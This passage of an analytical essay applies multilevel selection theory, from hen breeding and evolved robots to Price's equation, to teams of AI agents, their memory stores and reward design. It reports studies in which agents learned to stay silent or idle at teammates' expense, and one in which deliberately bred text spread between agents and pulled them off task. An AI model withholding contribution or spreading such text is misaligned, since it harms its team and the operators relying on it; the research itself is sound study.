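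In the second and third tasks, all the robots in a team earned the same from a large token, so the individual scores of unrelated robots didn't show which ones had pushed it. The researchers tried giving points only to the robots that pushed the token, while again equalising the number of gene sets and tests. In mixed teams, individual selection then outperformed team selection, though clones still did best. Waibel and colleagues suggest that clones had an easier problem because each had to coordinate with only one kind of teammate. The other robots each had nine different teammates, which changed every generation.

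Waibel and colleagues found that selecting teams is a slow way to improve members that differ from one another, even when it removes the reward for defection. They deliberately left out tasks that benefit from specialists, so their results don't show that identical members are best for every kind of team.

### A test of Hamilton's rule

The same researchers then tested how similar robots must be for altruism to evolve when selection acts only on individuals. In Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, groups of eight simulated robots collected food items. A robot that delivered an item could keep a reward *c* for itself or give the other seven a total benefit *b*, split equally among them.

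The researchers controlled relatedness by mixing clones. In a group with seven copies of one robot and one of another, on average three-quarters of a robot's groupmates are its clones, so *r* is 0.75. A group with three copies of one robot, three of another and two of a third has an *r* of 0.25. The researchers tested every combination of five levels of relatedness and five ratios of cost to benefit, running each 20 times for 500 generations.

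Altruism evolved whenever *r* was greater than *c*/*b*, as Hamilton's rule predicts. When *r* was lower, robots shared very little. Unrelated robots kept nearly all their food even when *c*/*b* was only 0.01. When *r* equalled *c*/*b*, the average level of sharing stayed near its starting point of one-half, but individual populations drifted to very different levels because selection favoured neither behaviour.

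Biologists often derive the rule by assuming that genes have small, independent effects, but neither assumption held for the robots. In the two treatments the researchers examined closely, more than 40% of the mutations they tried changed a robot's foraging performance by over a quarter. In nearly 60% of cases, a mutation's effect depended on another gene. The rule still gave the right answer, but the researchers had designed the benefits of sharing to add up in equal steps, so the experiment could not test the rule in situations like the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

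A later simulation study, *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* (2016), supports the finding about relatedness. Robots paired with their own clones evolved to help, while robots with random partners evolved to avoid helping and helped less often than they would have by accident.

### From fixed robots to agents that learn

The robots in these experiments had about thirty connections each and didn't learn during their lives. Later researchers used more capable agents and evolved other parts of them.

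In *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (2018), Wang and colleagues evolved the rewards from which agents learn. Each agent learned how to behave from its score in a game plus an internal reward, which a small neural network calculated. Evolution changed this reward network. Theory predicts that evolution will not make agents altruistic if they meet at random and each has its own reward network.

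One remedy is to match cooperative agents with each other. Wang and colleagues point out that this requires a reliable sign of how cooperative an agent is, and the games researchers normally use don't provide one. They also tried giving all the players in a game the same reward network and selecting that network by the group's total score. Agents then learned to cooperate even with random partners. Selection between groups acted on the shared reward network, although each agent still learned for itself.

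Groups can also do badly without any conflict between their members. In *Evolution of Collective AI Beyond Individual Optimization*, Takata, Maruyama and colleagues (2024) evolved single agents to follow a chemical trail, then periodically released 1,024 copies of the best one together. In the run they describe most closely, the group did best at around generation 500 and then got worse, although the agent still performed just as well alone. Across ten runs, agents that were about equally good alone formed groups of very different quality. The copies in each group were identical, so none of this was defection. A developer who tests agents one at a time could miss both agents that harm their groupmates, as the aggressive hens did, and agents that work well only alone.

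The most recent of these simulations, Chaturvedi, El-Gazzar and van Gerven's *Role Differentiation in a Coupled Resource Ecology under Multi-Level Selection* (2026), applies both levels of selection at once. Up to 50 agents move on a plane. An agent that moves more slowly than average gains resources by "grazing", so if all of them stop, none gains anything. When two agents overlap, resources flow from the richer to the poorer. An agent that stays rich enough for long enough produces an offspring, and one that stays poor for too long dies.

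Part of each agent's neural network is its own and passes to its offspring with mutations. The rest of the network and the rule that generates the mutations are the same for every agent in the group. An outer algorithm compares 50 groups at a time and selects only these shared parts. It scores groups on the resources their members gain by grazing, minus what they use up moving, and on how long the members live. Transfers between agents don't count directly toward the score.

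Over 2,000 rounds, the groups' scores and the amount their members exchanged both rose. In a longer run with the evolved parts, some agents lived mainly by grazing and others mainly by exchange. Individuals switched between the two, but the proportions stayed roughly stable even as agents died and new ones replaced them. Chaturvedi and colleagues then tested which evolved parts mattered. Replacing the mutation rule with random noise made groups only slightly worse. When the shared network was also replaced with a random one, groups gained almost nothing, although individuals were still being born and dying.

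Selection between groups can therefore shape what members have in common while selection within the group continues. However, the simulation had only three training runs. It also tested defection only weakly, because an agent could avoid the others but couldn't refuse to share once it touched a poorer one.

### How general the response is

Hens and robots are only a small part of the evidence. For *Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection revealed by a bibliometric review*, Marín, Clark and colleagues (2026) searched the biological literature and found 280 empirical studies that they count as support for multilevel selection, including 180 experiments and 100 studies of natural populations. Of the 280, 32 were studies of breeding by group selection, which almost always produced the higher yields farmers wanted.

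Some traits responded to group selection when individual selection had no effect. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* gives two examples, population size in flour beetles and leaf area in the plant *Arabidopsis*. The beetle groups formed at random, so group selection doesn't always require group members to be related.

The review counts a study among its 280 supporting studies if it explicitly measured selection at more than one level, even if selection among individuals was stronger. Among 21 studies that used contextual analysis in natural populations, selection at the two levels sometimes acted in the same direction and sometimes in opposite directions, and neither level was always stronger. The count is not a success rate, because the review left out 166 papers that called multilevel selection only a possible explanation, and in a preprint Marín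 and colleagues acknowledged an "obvious publication bias towards positive results". The search excluded computer science and engineering, so the count is weak evidence about machines.

There is therefore strong evidence that groups respond when people select among them, but much weaker evidence on how often selection between groups prevails in nature. The first finding matters more to a developer choosing among teams of AI agents, because the developer can decide how strongly to select between teams.

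A population can respond to group selection without evolving a way to suppress defection. In the robot experiments, the algorithm mutated each set of genes before cloning it, so a mutation could never appear in just one member of a team of clones. When the algorithm selected mixed teams by their total score, no robot could gain offspring at a teammate's expense. The robots didn't need to evolve policing, and the researchers didn't report any.

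Muir's breeding rule did much the same for the hens. A hen couldn't improve her family's chances by taking food from her sisters if the cage as a whole did worse. The hens became less harmful to one another, but this doesn't show that they could stop a harmful newcomer. In theory, aggression would become an advantage again if a farmer went back to breeding from the best individual layers. Breeding the selected line this way for several generations would show how quickly the pecking returned.

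## What AI agents inherit when a team is copied or replaced as a unit

A breeder who rejects a cage of hens rejects all their genes together, but an AI agent has several inherited parts that people can copy or replace separately. The between-group share of the variance, *F*, can therefore be close to 1 for one part of an agent and close to 0 for another.

A difference between agents matters to selection only if later agents inherit it. Suppose one of the hundred report readers skims its last three reports because the first seven have nearly filled its context. The next team's readers start with empty contexts, so the difference ends with that instance. But if the reader also writes "appendices can be skipped" in a file that later readers load, those readers inherit the shortcut. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a current product that keeps such files in memory stores, which are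 collections of text documents that developers can attach to later sessions.

### The inherited parts of an agent

Developers usually keep several of the inherited parts together. Anthropic's *Define your agent* describes an agent as a saved bundle of a model, a system prompt, tools and skills (files that explain how to do particular jobs). Each change creates a new numbered version. Google's *Building Managed Agents* recommends keeping instructions and skill files in a folder under version control.

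| Inherited part | Who copies it | How it comes to vary | Where it varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model's developer, or anyone who has the file | Training and retraining | Between teams, and within teams that mix models |
| Fine-tuned additions (small sets of extra numbers that adjust the weights) | Whoever trained them | Further training on particular data | Between teams, or between roles in a team |
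| System prompt | The operator, or a program that rewrites prompts | People or models edit it | Between roles in a team, and between teams |
| Stored memory | The system that loads it, and agents that rewrite it | Agents add, change and delete notes | Between teams with separate stores, and between notes in one store |
| Skill and tool files | Users, operators and agents, often one file at a time | People or models edit them | Within and between teams |
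| Code that organises the team | The operator | People or models redesign it | Only between teams |

The organising code determines which agent does what, in which order, and which agent checks the result. Each team has only one copy of this code, so V_W is zero, and *F* is 1 whenever the code differs between teams.

Prompts nearly always differ within a team, because its members have different jobs. In an example from Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration*, a lead agent runs on Claude Opus 5.5, and a code reviewer and a test writer run on the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, each with its own prompt. If every team has these three roles, the members differ much as a liver cell differs from a skin cell. Every copy of the team has the same differences, so they don't give one member more descendants than another.

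A developer can copy such a team as a unit. The lead's saved definition lists up to 20 other agents, each fixed to a particular version. If the developer later improves the reviewer, teams that list the old version keep using it until someone updates their lead. Teams can therefore vary in which version of the same reviewer they use. The lead can also create extra agents during a job and write their prompts. The system doesn't save these agents, so a copied team doesn't inherit their prompts, although it may inherit the lead's tendency to write similar ones.

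Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature of its coding tool, in which a lead session starts several teammates that send one another messages. New teammates load the same project instructions and skills as the lead, but not its conversation. When the session ends, the system deletes the file that records the team's membership, and developers can't write such a file in advance. They can save individual roles, such as a security reviewer, and reuse them. So a developer can easily copy the roles of a successful team one by one, but has to reassemble the team each time.

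A single system can also pass on some traits through the team and others through individual agents. In *EvoTeam* (2026), the rules for how members hand work to one another stay with the team that developed them, while agents keep their skills when they join other teams. The rules can therefore spread only if the team does well, but a skill can spread by making one agent look useful, even if it makes that agent's teammates less effective.

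### Four ways to make the next team

Whether cooperation spreads depends on *F* and on whether a member can gain descendants at its teammates' expense. An operator can change either one independently.

| How the next teams are made | *F* | Can a member leave more copies than its teammates? |
|---|---|---|
| The operator copies whole teams, each running on one model | About 1 for weights | No |
| The operator copies whole teams that mix models | Anywhere from 0 to nearly 1 | No |
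| The operator copies the best members of a team into the next one | 0 with a single team; at least about 1/*k* if *k* members found each of many teams | Yes |
| Users copy whatever works from an open pool | 1/*n* if teams of *n* form at random; higher if users fill teams with copies | Yes |

#### One model per team

Suppose an operator runs a thousand teams of ten, half on model A and half on model B, and copies or deletes only whole teams. Members of a team have identical weights, so *F* is 1 for any trait that depends on weights alone. If a changeover between models leaves one team in twenty with a single member on the other model, V_W is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0045. The total variance is 0.25, so *F* is still 0.98.

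Anthropic lets an agent hand work to copies of itself, which have the same model, prompt, tools and skills. If a team consists only of such copies, *F* is 1 for the whole saved definition.

A high *F* doesn't mean that selection is happening. If all thousand teams run on model A, the weights don't vary within or between teams, and *F* is zero divided by zero. The members may cooperate well because of how the developer trained the model, but choosing among these teams can only change what differs between them, such as their prompts. It can't improve the weights or stop them from getting worse.

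#### Mixed models, copied together

Mixed teams are common. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a writing service in which a small Haiku model handles incoming requests and larger Opus models write the drafts. If every team had one Haiku lead and nine Opus writers, V_W would be 0.09 for any trait that differs between the two models, and V_B and *F* would both be 0.

If designs vary, *F* can be higher. Suppose teams use two models, only one of which cooperates. If the cooperating model runs 80% of the members in half the teams and 20% in the other half, *F* is 0.36, as in the earlier example with two groups of ten. In that example, with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, the cooperators' share fell from 50% to 49.3% because defectors left more copies than cooperators in the same group.

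When the operator copies whole teams, defectors lose that advantage. A team that earns three copies gets three copies of every member, including the ones that did least. The within-group part of Price's equation is zero although V_W is not, which leaves:

average *w* × change in the cooperators' share = (*b* − *c*)V_B

Cooperation now spreads whenever *b* is greater than *c* and the teams differ. With the same numbers as before, each member leaves 10.8 copies in the more cooperative teams and 10.2 in the others, so the cooperators' share rises to 50.9%. Cooperation still spreads slowly when *F* is low, as it did for the mixed teams of simulated robots.

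The operator can lose this protection accidentally. If someone starts replacing each team's reviewer with whichever reviewer approves the most code per hour, reviewers again compete on their own scores. A reviewer that approves everything will spread, even though its teams will ship more faulty code.

#### Choosing the best members

Many operators would keep the best members of a team and build the next team from them. In the group of ten with eight cooperators and two defectors, a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1, the defectors score 14 and the cooperators 13. If the operator keeps the two highest scorers and makes five copies of each, the next team consists entirely of defectors, and the average score drops from 13.2 to 10.

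Running many teams doesn't help cooperation spread if each team supplies the founders of exactly one successor. With two founders per team, *F* is at least about one-half, which would be high enough for that if better teams left more successors. But every team leaves one, so there is no selection between teams, and agents compete only for a place among the founders.

In *Group-Evolving Agents*, Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) call a group of agents the fundamental unit of evolution. Their system improves the software around a coding model, such as its tools and workflow. In each round, it selects two parent agents and gives each the combined records of what both have tried. Each parent then modifies its own code to produce a new agent, and both new agents join an archive from which the system selects later parents.

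The sharing improved performance. The group method's best agent solved 71.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repair tasks, while a comparison method that evolved about the same number of agents in separate lines reached 56.7%. The group method's best agent had drawn on 17 earlier agents, compared with 9 for the comparison method's best agent.

Yet the system ranks agents individually, by how many tasks each one solves and how much its successes differ from those of similar agents. It never compares one pair with another, so there is no selection between groups in Price's sense, and the result is evidence only for pooling experience.

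Ranking individuals does no harm in this system because the agents don't solve the tasks together, and the software collects their records automatically. If each agent could decide what to put in the pool, it would probably benefit from withholding useful records, because they also help its partner's descendants, which compete for the same two places as parents.

Operators also need to know which members were the best. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) notes that it is hard to assign responsibility when a team fails, because someone has to work out what each agent saw, what it told the others and how they used it. An operator who avoids this work by using a simple score, such as reports finished per unit of computing, will favour skimmers.

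In *Evolve as a Team* (2026), agents compare evidence after a task. They revise their own prompts and skills first, then their notes about teammates, and finally the team's roles and shared rules. This changes the members without making them compete to be copied.

#### An open pool

In an open pool, people share prompts and skill files that anyone can copy. Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market is a simple model of this copying. If users assembled teams at random from such a pool, *F* would be only 1/*n*, as in any randomly formed groups.

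Users probably don't choose at random, though. Suppose a fraction *s* of them fill a whole team with copies of one prompt, while the others draw every member at random. Then:

*F* = *s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*

If 30% of users do this with teams of ten, *F* is 0.37, and the benefit of cooperating needs to be only 2.7 times what the cooperator gives up, instead of ten times. The users' habits matter more than team size, since *F* would still be 0.31 in teams of a hundred.

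Popular prompts can make a whole pool alike, but this does not raise *F*, which measures how much more alike teammates are than two agents drawn at random from the pool. In eight of ten runs where agents in the market paid for the text they produced, all 20 final prompts descended from a single founder. When agents were instead fined for wrong answers, an average of about five founders still had descendants at the end, and accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. A team drawn from a pool with one founder would consist of close relatives, but any two agents drawn at random from that pool would be close relatives too.

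### Instances as workers, weights as the queen

In the insect colonies that Twyman and Gardner modelled, workers can't compete with one another to reproduce, even if they differ genetically, because only the queen reproduces. Like a worker, an AI instance doesn't produce descendants. It can read thousands of reports without changing its weights, and when it stops, no new weights descend from it. An instance that skims the reports spreads its weights no further than its careful teammates do. If the developer withdraws the model because its reports are poor, the weights stop spreading. Selection on weights therefore can't favour behaviour that benefits one instance at the expense of another with the same weights, although training might still produce such behaviour by accident.

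In some ways, instances of one model are more united than ants, because they have identical weights, while worker ants differ genetically from one another and from their queen. The instances are more like the cells of a body, except that cells acquire mutations.

An ant queen lives in one nest, but one set of weights can run in many thousands of teams at once. In terms of selection on weights, all these teams belong to one colony, and the rival colonies are other models. Suppose two shops use the same model to compete for customers. If one shop's agent wins a sale from the other's, the model is no more successful than before. Selection on weights therefore doesn't favour beating the other shop, even if both owners want that. Selection on prompts can favour it, because the losing shop may copy the winner's prompts.

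In an insect colony, workers feed the larvae that become new queens, so the colony's work directly supports its reproduction. For AI agents, a developer rather than the team of instances produces new weights, guided by sales, tests and other evidence that only partly reflects how well any one team worked.

The comparison weakens further if the developer trains the next model on records of what instances did. Only the instances whose records the developer selects then influence later weights, so they resemble worker insects that lay some eggs of their own. Behaviour that makes a record more likely to be selected could then spread, whether or not it helped the team.

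### How shared text can evolve against its team

The larger problem for the comparison is that instances can pass on text. They read one another's notes and repeat parts of them in messages and new files. They copy some notes more often than others, and those aren't necessarily the most useful ones.

Suppose a team keeps 100 notes and rewrites its collection after every job. A useful note leaves one copy on average, while a note that merely sounds important leaves 1.2. If the collection starts with one note of the second kind, its copies make up about 6% of the collection after 10 jobs, 28% after 20 and 71% after 30, even if all the agents have identical weights throughout.

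This is within-group selection among notes. They compete for space because a collection can hold only so many and an agent can read only so much at once. Anthropic's memory stores, for example, accept no new notes after the 10,000th. Notes that sound important but aren't useful are the defectors, because they take up space that useful notes would have filled and so make every agent in the team do worse.

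Selection between groups can work against them only if teams keep separate stores and successful teams' stores get copied more often. If all teams read and write the same store, there is only one group of notes and V_B is zero. Sharing one store gives every team access to every lesson, but teams can then no longer abandon a bad collection for a better one.

Text also meets the other requirements for evolution. According to *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), ideas stored in agents' memories persisted almost perfectly, while the versions agents wrote into new files were often reworded or incomplete.

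In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) bred text for its ability to pass from agent to agent and gave it to one member of a six-agent team working on a software project. In some cases the text spread to much of the team and drew agents away from their task. This happened even when all the agents ran on the same model with identical weights.

Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, more capable models tended to resist them, and a short warning in the system prompt stopped nearly all of the spread. The researchers had also deliberately selected the text for its ability to spread, so the experiment shows that text can spread even when it harms a team, but not how often such text would arise in ordinary work.

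A phrase or habit can also spread through a whole team by luck. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) studies agents that repeatedly propose names for the same thing and adapt to one another's choices. They can settle on a shared name even if no name has an advantage. Chance matters most in small populations and when agents exchange little information. Anyone who finds the same odd instruction throughout a team's files therefore needs to know how often an instruction would spread that far by chance before concluding that selection favoured it.

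Useful text can also fail to spread, partly because of where it is stored. *Evolving Agent Teams* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a supervisor agent that repeatedly redesigned a team writing fast code for graphics processors. The fourth team recommended a technique in its own report but not in the shared file of lessons. The next three teams ignored the recommendation and kept failing at the same problem. The supervisor then added a member to collect findings from all the earlier teams and required later teams to read the resulting summary. The eighth team got the technique to work in a test.

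Developers can limit competition among notes, and some of the methods resemble mechanisms biologists have found in bodies and colonies. Anthropic lets developers make a memory store read-only. Agents can then use its notes, but nothing they write during a job enters the store, much as mutations in skin cells don't enter an animal's eggs or sperm. The system also records every change to a store, so developers can restore an earlier version of a note, usually for at least 30 days.

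Policing is also possible. In one mode of Claude Code, a classifier reviews each message between agents and blocks some before they arrive. Anthropic has also introduced a process called dreaming, which runs between jobs, reviews past sessions and memory stores, and selects what to keep. The developer can approve the changes first or let the process make them automatically.

In dreaming, a model judges which notes to keep instead of leaving them to compete, which helps only if it judges well. If a note is persuasive enough that agents copy it, a similar model might keep it for the same reason. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, identifies a related weakness in systems where the same model proposes and evaluates changes, since the standard for success comes mostly from the model itself. Judging notes by the results of teams that used them would be safer,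 though slower.

### Whether retraining is reproduction

Notes and prompts clearly have descendants, but it is less clear that weights do. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey describes current AI as "persistence without descent". Developers repeatedly retrain and update large language models, and each version keeps improvements from the one before. Rainey compares this to Lamarckian inheritance, in which parents pass on what they acquired during their lives. But the model is one continuing system that changes, rather than a population of parents and offspring.

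In Price's equation, if every model has exactly one successor, all models have the same *w*, so the covariance between *w* and any trait is zero. Any change then comes from the last term, the average of *w* × Δ*x*, which the earlier calculations set to zero by assuming exact copies. Suppose a developer retrains its only model, and the share of reports that it skims falls from 20% to 5%. This improvement comes from how the developer trained the model, not from selection between or within groups.

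Several systems with "evolving" in their names also work this way, more like an animal learning than a species evolving. Cao and colleagues describe a supervisor that tried more than 100 team designs in one project, one after another, each in response to the last one's problems. They state that the method uses no population. *EvoGroup* (2026) likewise produces a single sequence of versions of the code around an agent.

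Retraining becomes reproduction when one model gives rise to several. A developer might copy a model's weights, fine-tune the copies on different data, keep the best few and repeat. The copies would then meet all three of Lewontin's conditions. Exact copying alone would not be enough, because selection requires differences among the copies. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, lists copying followed by fine-tuning as one way language models could reproduce, but does not test it.

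Hintze tested other ways of reproducing with very small models, and some produced offspring that could also reproduce and that inherited harmless copying errors. Reproducing by teaching a successor was still too expensive and technically difficult for a large model. Weights can therefore descend from earlier weights in principle, but whether they do in practice depends mostly on how developers choose among versions.

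Under Rainey's standard, larger entities such as businesses could also reproduce. Businesses vary and compete but don't ordinarily have offspring. If a company stored its routines, knowledge and training methods in a portable AI system, other people could copy the system into a new setting and recruit staff to work with it. The new organisation would resemble its parent in ways that it could pass on.

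Suppose a developer copies a saved team's roles, prompts, skills and memory to a second company, and both companies then revise their copies. The original team now has two lines of descendants, and other companies may copy one more often than the other. Both lines can run on the same weights. If the model's developer retrains those weights and both companies switch to the new version, both lines will change at once, but neither will have inherited the change from the original team.

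## Training a team of agents on a shared reward

When a developer keeps one set of weights and deletes another, no instance can gain at the expense of another instance with the same weights. Training, however, responds to what individual instances do. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and a program gives each attempt a numerical reward. The program then adjusts the weights to make the behaviour in the attempts with higher rewards more likely.

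GRPO (group relative policy optimization) trains a model by comparing several of its attempts at the same task. Each attempt's score is its reward minus the average reward of the set, divided by the spread of those rewards. The "group" in the name is this set of attempts, not a team of agents. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes GRPO as fast becoming the standard for training agents.

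When teams of agents attempt a task, the developer must choose whose reward to use and what to compare it with. These choices determine which level of selection acts on the agents' behaviour, even if all the agents share the same weights.

### Three ways to score the same team

Price's equation applies to training if the population consists of a model's possible answers to a prompt, rather than of agents. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives this version, in which *w* is the factor by which an update multiplies an answer's probability. The change in how common a trait is among the answers then equals the covariance between *w* and the trait.

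They tested the equation on a small language model that learned multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint, but the reward depended only on whether the answer was right. When at least half of the hints in training were correct, some of the models ended up following almost every hint, including wrong ones. The covariances, summed over training, matched the measured change to within 1.6 percentage points. The equation accounts for each update after the fact but can't forecast the next one.

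The same reasoning extends to teams, though the derivation below, from Price's equation, is not a published result. Suppose ten instances of one model form a team, and each independently cooperates half the time. Cooperating lowers an instance's own score by 1 (*c* = 1) and brings the team a shared benefit of 3 (*b* = 3). The instances have identical weights but act differently in a given run, so the total variance in cooperation is 0.25. Some teams have more cooperators by chance, so the variance between teams, V_B, is 0.25 / 10 = 0.025, and the variance within teams, V_W, is the remaining 0.225. If updates are small, the push towards cooperation is proportional to the covariance between an agent's score and whether it cooperated.

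| How the program scores an agent | Push towards cooperation | With these numbers | Behaviour that spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own reward, compared with its teammates' | −*c*V_W | −0.225 | Defection |
| Its own reward, compared with that of all agents in all teams | (*b* − *c*)V_B − *c*V_W | −0.175 | Defection |
| Its team's average reward, compared with other teams' | (*b* − *c*)V_B | +0.05 | Cooperation |

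Comparing teammates with each other cancels out the shared benefit and leaves only the cost of cooperating. Comparing agents across teams gives cooperators a credit of only 0.05 for being in slightly more cooperative teams. For training to favor cooperation, *b* would have to be more than ten times *c*, as in any randomly formed groups of ten. The third arrangement works like copying whole teams, so *b* only has to be greater than *c*. GRPO also divides by the spread of rewards, which changes the size of each update but not its direction.

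Under either of the first two arrangements, an instance that defects tends to score well, and the update then makes defection more likely in all ten. The average reward falls from 1 to 0, although it would be 2 if everyone cooperated.

Identical weights do not suppress defection unless the credit also goes to the team. In the robot experiments, selecting single clones worked as well as selecting whole teams of them, because copying a robot copied everything that determined its behaviour. A training update instead selects a particular action that one instance happened to take, and its teammates, with the same weights, may have done the opposite.

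### Agents that learned to keep quiet

Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, ran an experiment similar to the last two rows of the table. Four copies of a small language model each received a private number between 1 and 99. The team succeeded if at least one member submitted all four numbers in order, so members had to share their numbers. In one version, every member received the team's score, and the program compared eight teams that attempted the same problem. In the other, an agent earned a reward only if its own list was correct, and the program compared all 32 agents in the eight teams.

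After 200 updates, teams with a shared reward solved 93% of new problems, compared with 13% for teams with individual rewards. Both started below 2%. A third version, trained to imitate successful teams, reached 35%.

With the shared reward, about 80% of teams settled on a routine in which each member broadcast its number once. With individual rewards, more and more agents read their teammates' numbers before sending their own. By the end, 85% of those teams had at least one member that never sent anything.

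Jha and colleagues also compared agents that never sent a message with agents that did. Late in training with individual rewards, the silent agents submitted a correct list 5.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% for the others, but a silent agent's team was about 6 percentage points less likely to succeed. Silence thus gave an agent an advantage within its team while harming the team, as defection does in the table. The same pattern appeared early in training with the shared reward, but there only the harm to the team affected the update.

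The silent agents don't seem to have planned to stay silent. In their written reasoning, they mentioned rewards or credit in 1% of turns and said they intended to send their number in 47%. Many received a teammate's message before sending their own, then spent their remaining turns on their inbox. As with the terse agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' market, the behaviour could spread without any agent calculating that it was advantageous.

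Individual rewards did no harm in a second task, where four agents searched a maze for an exit that any of them could find alone. Teams found it about 90% of the time with either kind of reward. Jha and colleagues attribute this to teammates' reports, which help each agent reach the exit itself. That explains why agents read reports but not why they sent them, since only the first agent to reach the exit earned a reward. The agents had first learned to imitate scripted searchers that reported dead ends, and later training changed their messages very little, so they may have kept reporting out of habit. Both experiments used very small models and only one training run per condition.

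Larger models show the same tendency when two copies play against each other. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models from several families in three games, rewarding each player only for its own payoff. In one game, two players divide ten coins per round. Each coin is worth 10 to one player and 1 to the other, and each player has only half of the information that determines who values the coins more. The players exchange messages and then say how many coins they want. If the coins always go to whoever values them more, each player averages 50 per round.

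The models learned to be honest about their information but then claim all the coins, which earned them 27.5 each. Every model ended up playing greedily in all three games, though some had cooperated more at the start.

### How much weight the team's payoff needs

A developer doesn't have to choose between purely individual and purely shared rewards. Suppose an agent's score is its own payoff times 1 − λ plus the team's total payoff times λ. In the example, cooperating changes the agent's own payoff by *b*/*n* − *c*, or −0.7, and the team's total by *b* − *c*, or 2. Cooperating therefore raises the score when

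λ > (*c* − *b*/*n*) / (*b* − *b*/*n*)

which is 0.7 / 2.7, or about 0.26. In a team of a hundred the threshold is 0.33, close to *c*/*b*.

λ plays the part of relatedness here. The mixed score counts the agent's own payoff in full and each teammate's payoff at a fraction λ, just as Hamilton's rule counts the reproduction of others at a fraction *r*. The top of the formula is the cooperator's net loss, and the bottom is what its teammates gain.

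Cooperation would also spread with purely individual rewards if the instances behaved similarly enough, with a correlation above 0.26 between their choices in the same run. Identical weights don't guarantee this, since each instance chooses separately. In the example, the correlation is zero.

The rule holds only if the developer mixes in the team's total payoff. If the developer uses the team's average instead, λ must be above 0.78 in a team of ten and above 0.98 in a team of a hundred, because averaging divides the effect of each agent's contribution by the size of the team.

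In Wang and colleagues' study, evolution set the game-playing agents' internal rewards, whereas here the developer sets λ directly. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) suggests that bodies and colonies have similarly shaped the incentives of their parts. When a joint change would benefit the whole but no part gains by changing alone, selection on the whole can favour arrangements that make cooperation the better choice for each part.

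Piche and colleagues also tried λ = 1, rewarding both players for the sum of their payoffs. In the coin game, two such players earned 49.9 each, almost the maximum. But against greedy players, which had trained only on their own payoffs, they earned 17.5 while the greedy players earned 50.6. A high λ changes an agent's own behavior but doesn't ensure that its partners cooperate too. This matters less in a closed team than in a market that anyone's agent can join.

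The researchers' solution, Advantage Alignment, in effect changes λ during the game. An agent's training counts the partner's payoff as a benefit when the agent has recently done well and as a harm when the agent has recently done badly. In the coin game, agents trained this way averaged 41.6 with one another. Against greedy players they earned 26.2 to the greedy players' 30.0, so they lost much less than unconditional cooperators did. However, two of eight training runs still ended in greedy play. The agents also learned to exploit unconditional cooperators somewhat, earning 44.9 to the cooperators' 37.1.

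### Why members may stop contributing

A shared reward encourages cooperation less as the team grows. When the score is the team's average reward, one agent's cooperation raises it by (*b* − *c*)/*n*, which is 0.2 in a team of ten and 0.02 in a team of a hundred. The push towards cooperation in the table, 0.05, would be 0.005 in a team of a hundred.

Using the team's total would keep the gain at 2, but random differences in what teammates do would also change the score by more. Either way, an agent's own choice accounts for only 1/*n* of the variance in its team's reward, and the rest comes from its teammates. With GRPO's division by the spread, the push still shrinks as a team grows from ten agents to a hundred, but by a factor of about three rather than ten.

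How much this slows training depends on what the members do. If they all share weights and face the same choice, each run of an *n*-member team provides *n* examples of that choice. A larger team then needs about as many runs as a small one, though each run uses more computing. If each member has a different role, each run provides only one example per role, so the number of runs also has to grow with the team.

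In a large team with many roles, an agent's effort may therefore barely affect its training, and the agent may never learn to contribute. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* lists this among the known failures of shared rewards and calls it "free-riding". With a purely shared reward, all the agents get the same score, so an idle agent does no better than its teammates, despite what the name suggests, and nothing selects for defectors. The failure occurs because the shared score doesn't show which agents helped, which is called the credit assignment problem.

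Idleness can have other causes too. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found it in a team of only two, where effort should be easy to detect. They studied ReMA, which solves mathematics problems with two agents that share weights and take turns. One plans, the other works through the steps, and both receive the same reward for the final answer.

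As training went on, the second agent often produced blank replies or just repeated the plan. The researchers measured its influence by hiding its messages from the model and checking how much the next message changed. This influence fell almost to zero. On a standard set of 500 problems, the trained pair scored 74.4%, down from 75.0% before training. Instructing the agents not to give trivial replies raised the score only to 75.6%.

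Zhang and colleagues traced much of the problem to the training formula, which divided each run's effect by its number of turns. A successful run of two turns therefore reinforced each turn three times as strongly as a successful run of six. Runs with an idle agent tended to be shorter, so the formula favoured them. The researchers also say that short runs are penalised less when they fail, but under their formula they are penalised more, because the penalty is divided by a smaller number. The bias towards idleness should therefore come from successful runs.

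Removing the division helped but didn't solve the problem. The researchers also rewarded messages that influenced the next step, averaging over similar messages in other runs. They rewarded the second agent for discarding its earlier work when that made a correct answer more likely. The table shows average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Model size | One agent, trained alone | Two agents, original training | Two agents, revised training |
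|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55.1 | 52.0 | 58.4 |
| 14 billion parameters | 58.1 | 57.2 | 62.5 |

With the original training, two agents did worse than one. When the researchers restored the division by turns in the smaller model, its score on a set of olympiad problems fell from 52.3 to 47.9. Without the reward for influence, it fell to 45.3. Both the formula and the missing credit therefore seem to have hurt performance.

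### Giving each agent credit without restarting the competition

Rewarding agents separately could bring back the competition that a shared reward removes. Whether it does depends on what the separate reward measures.

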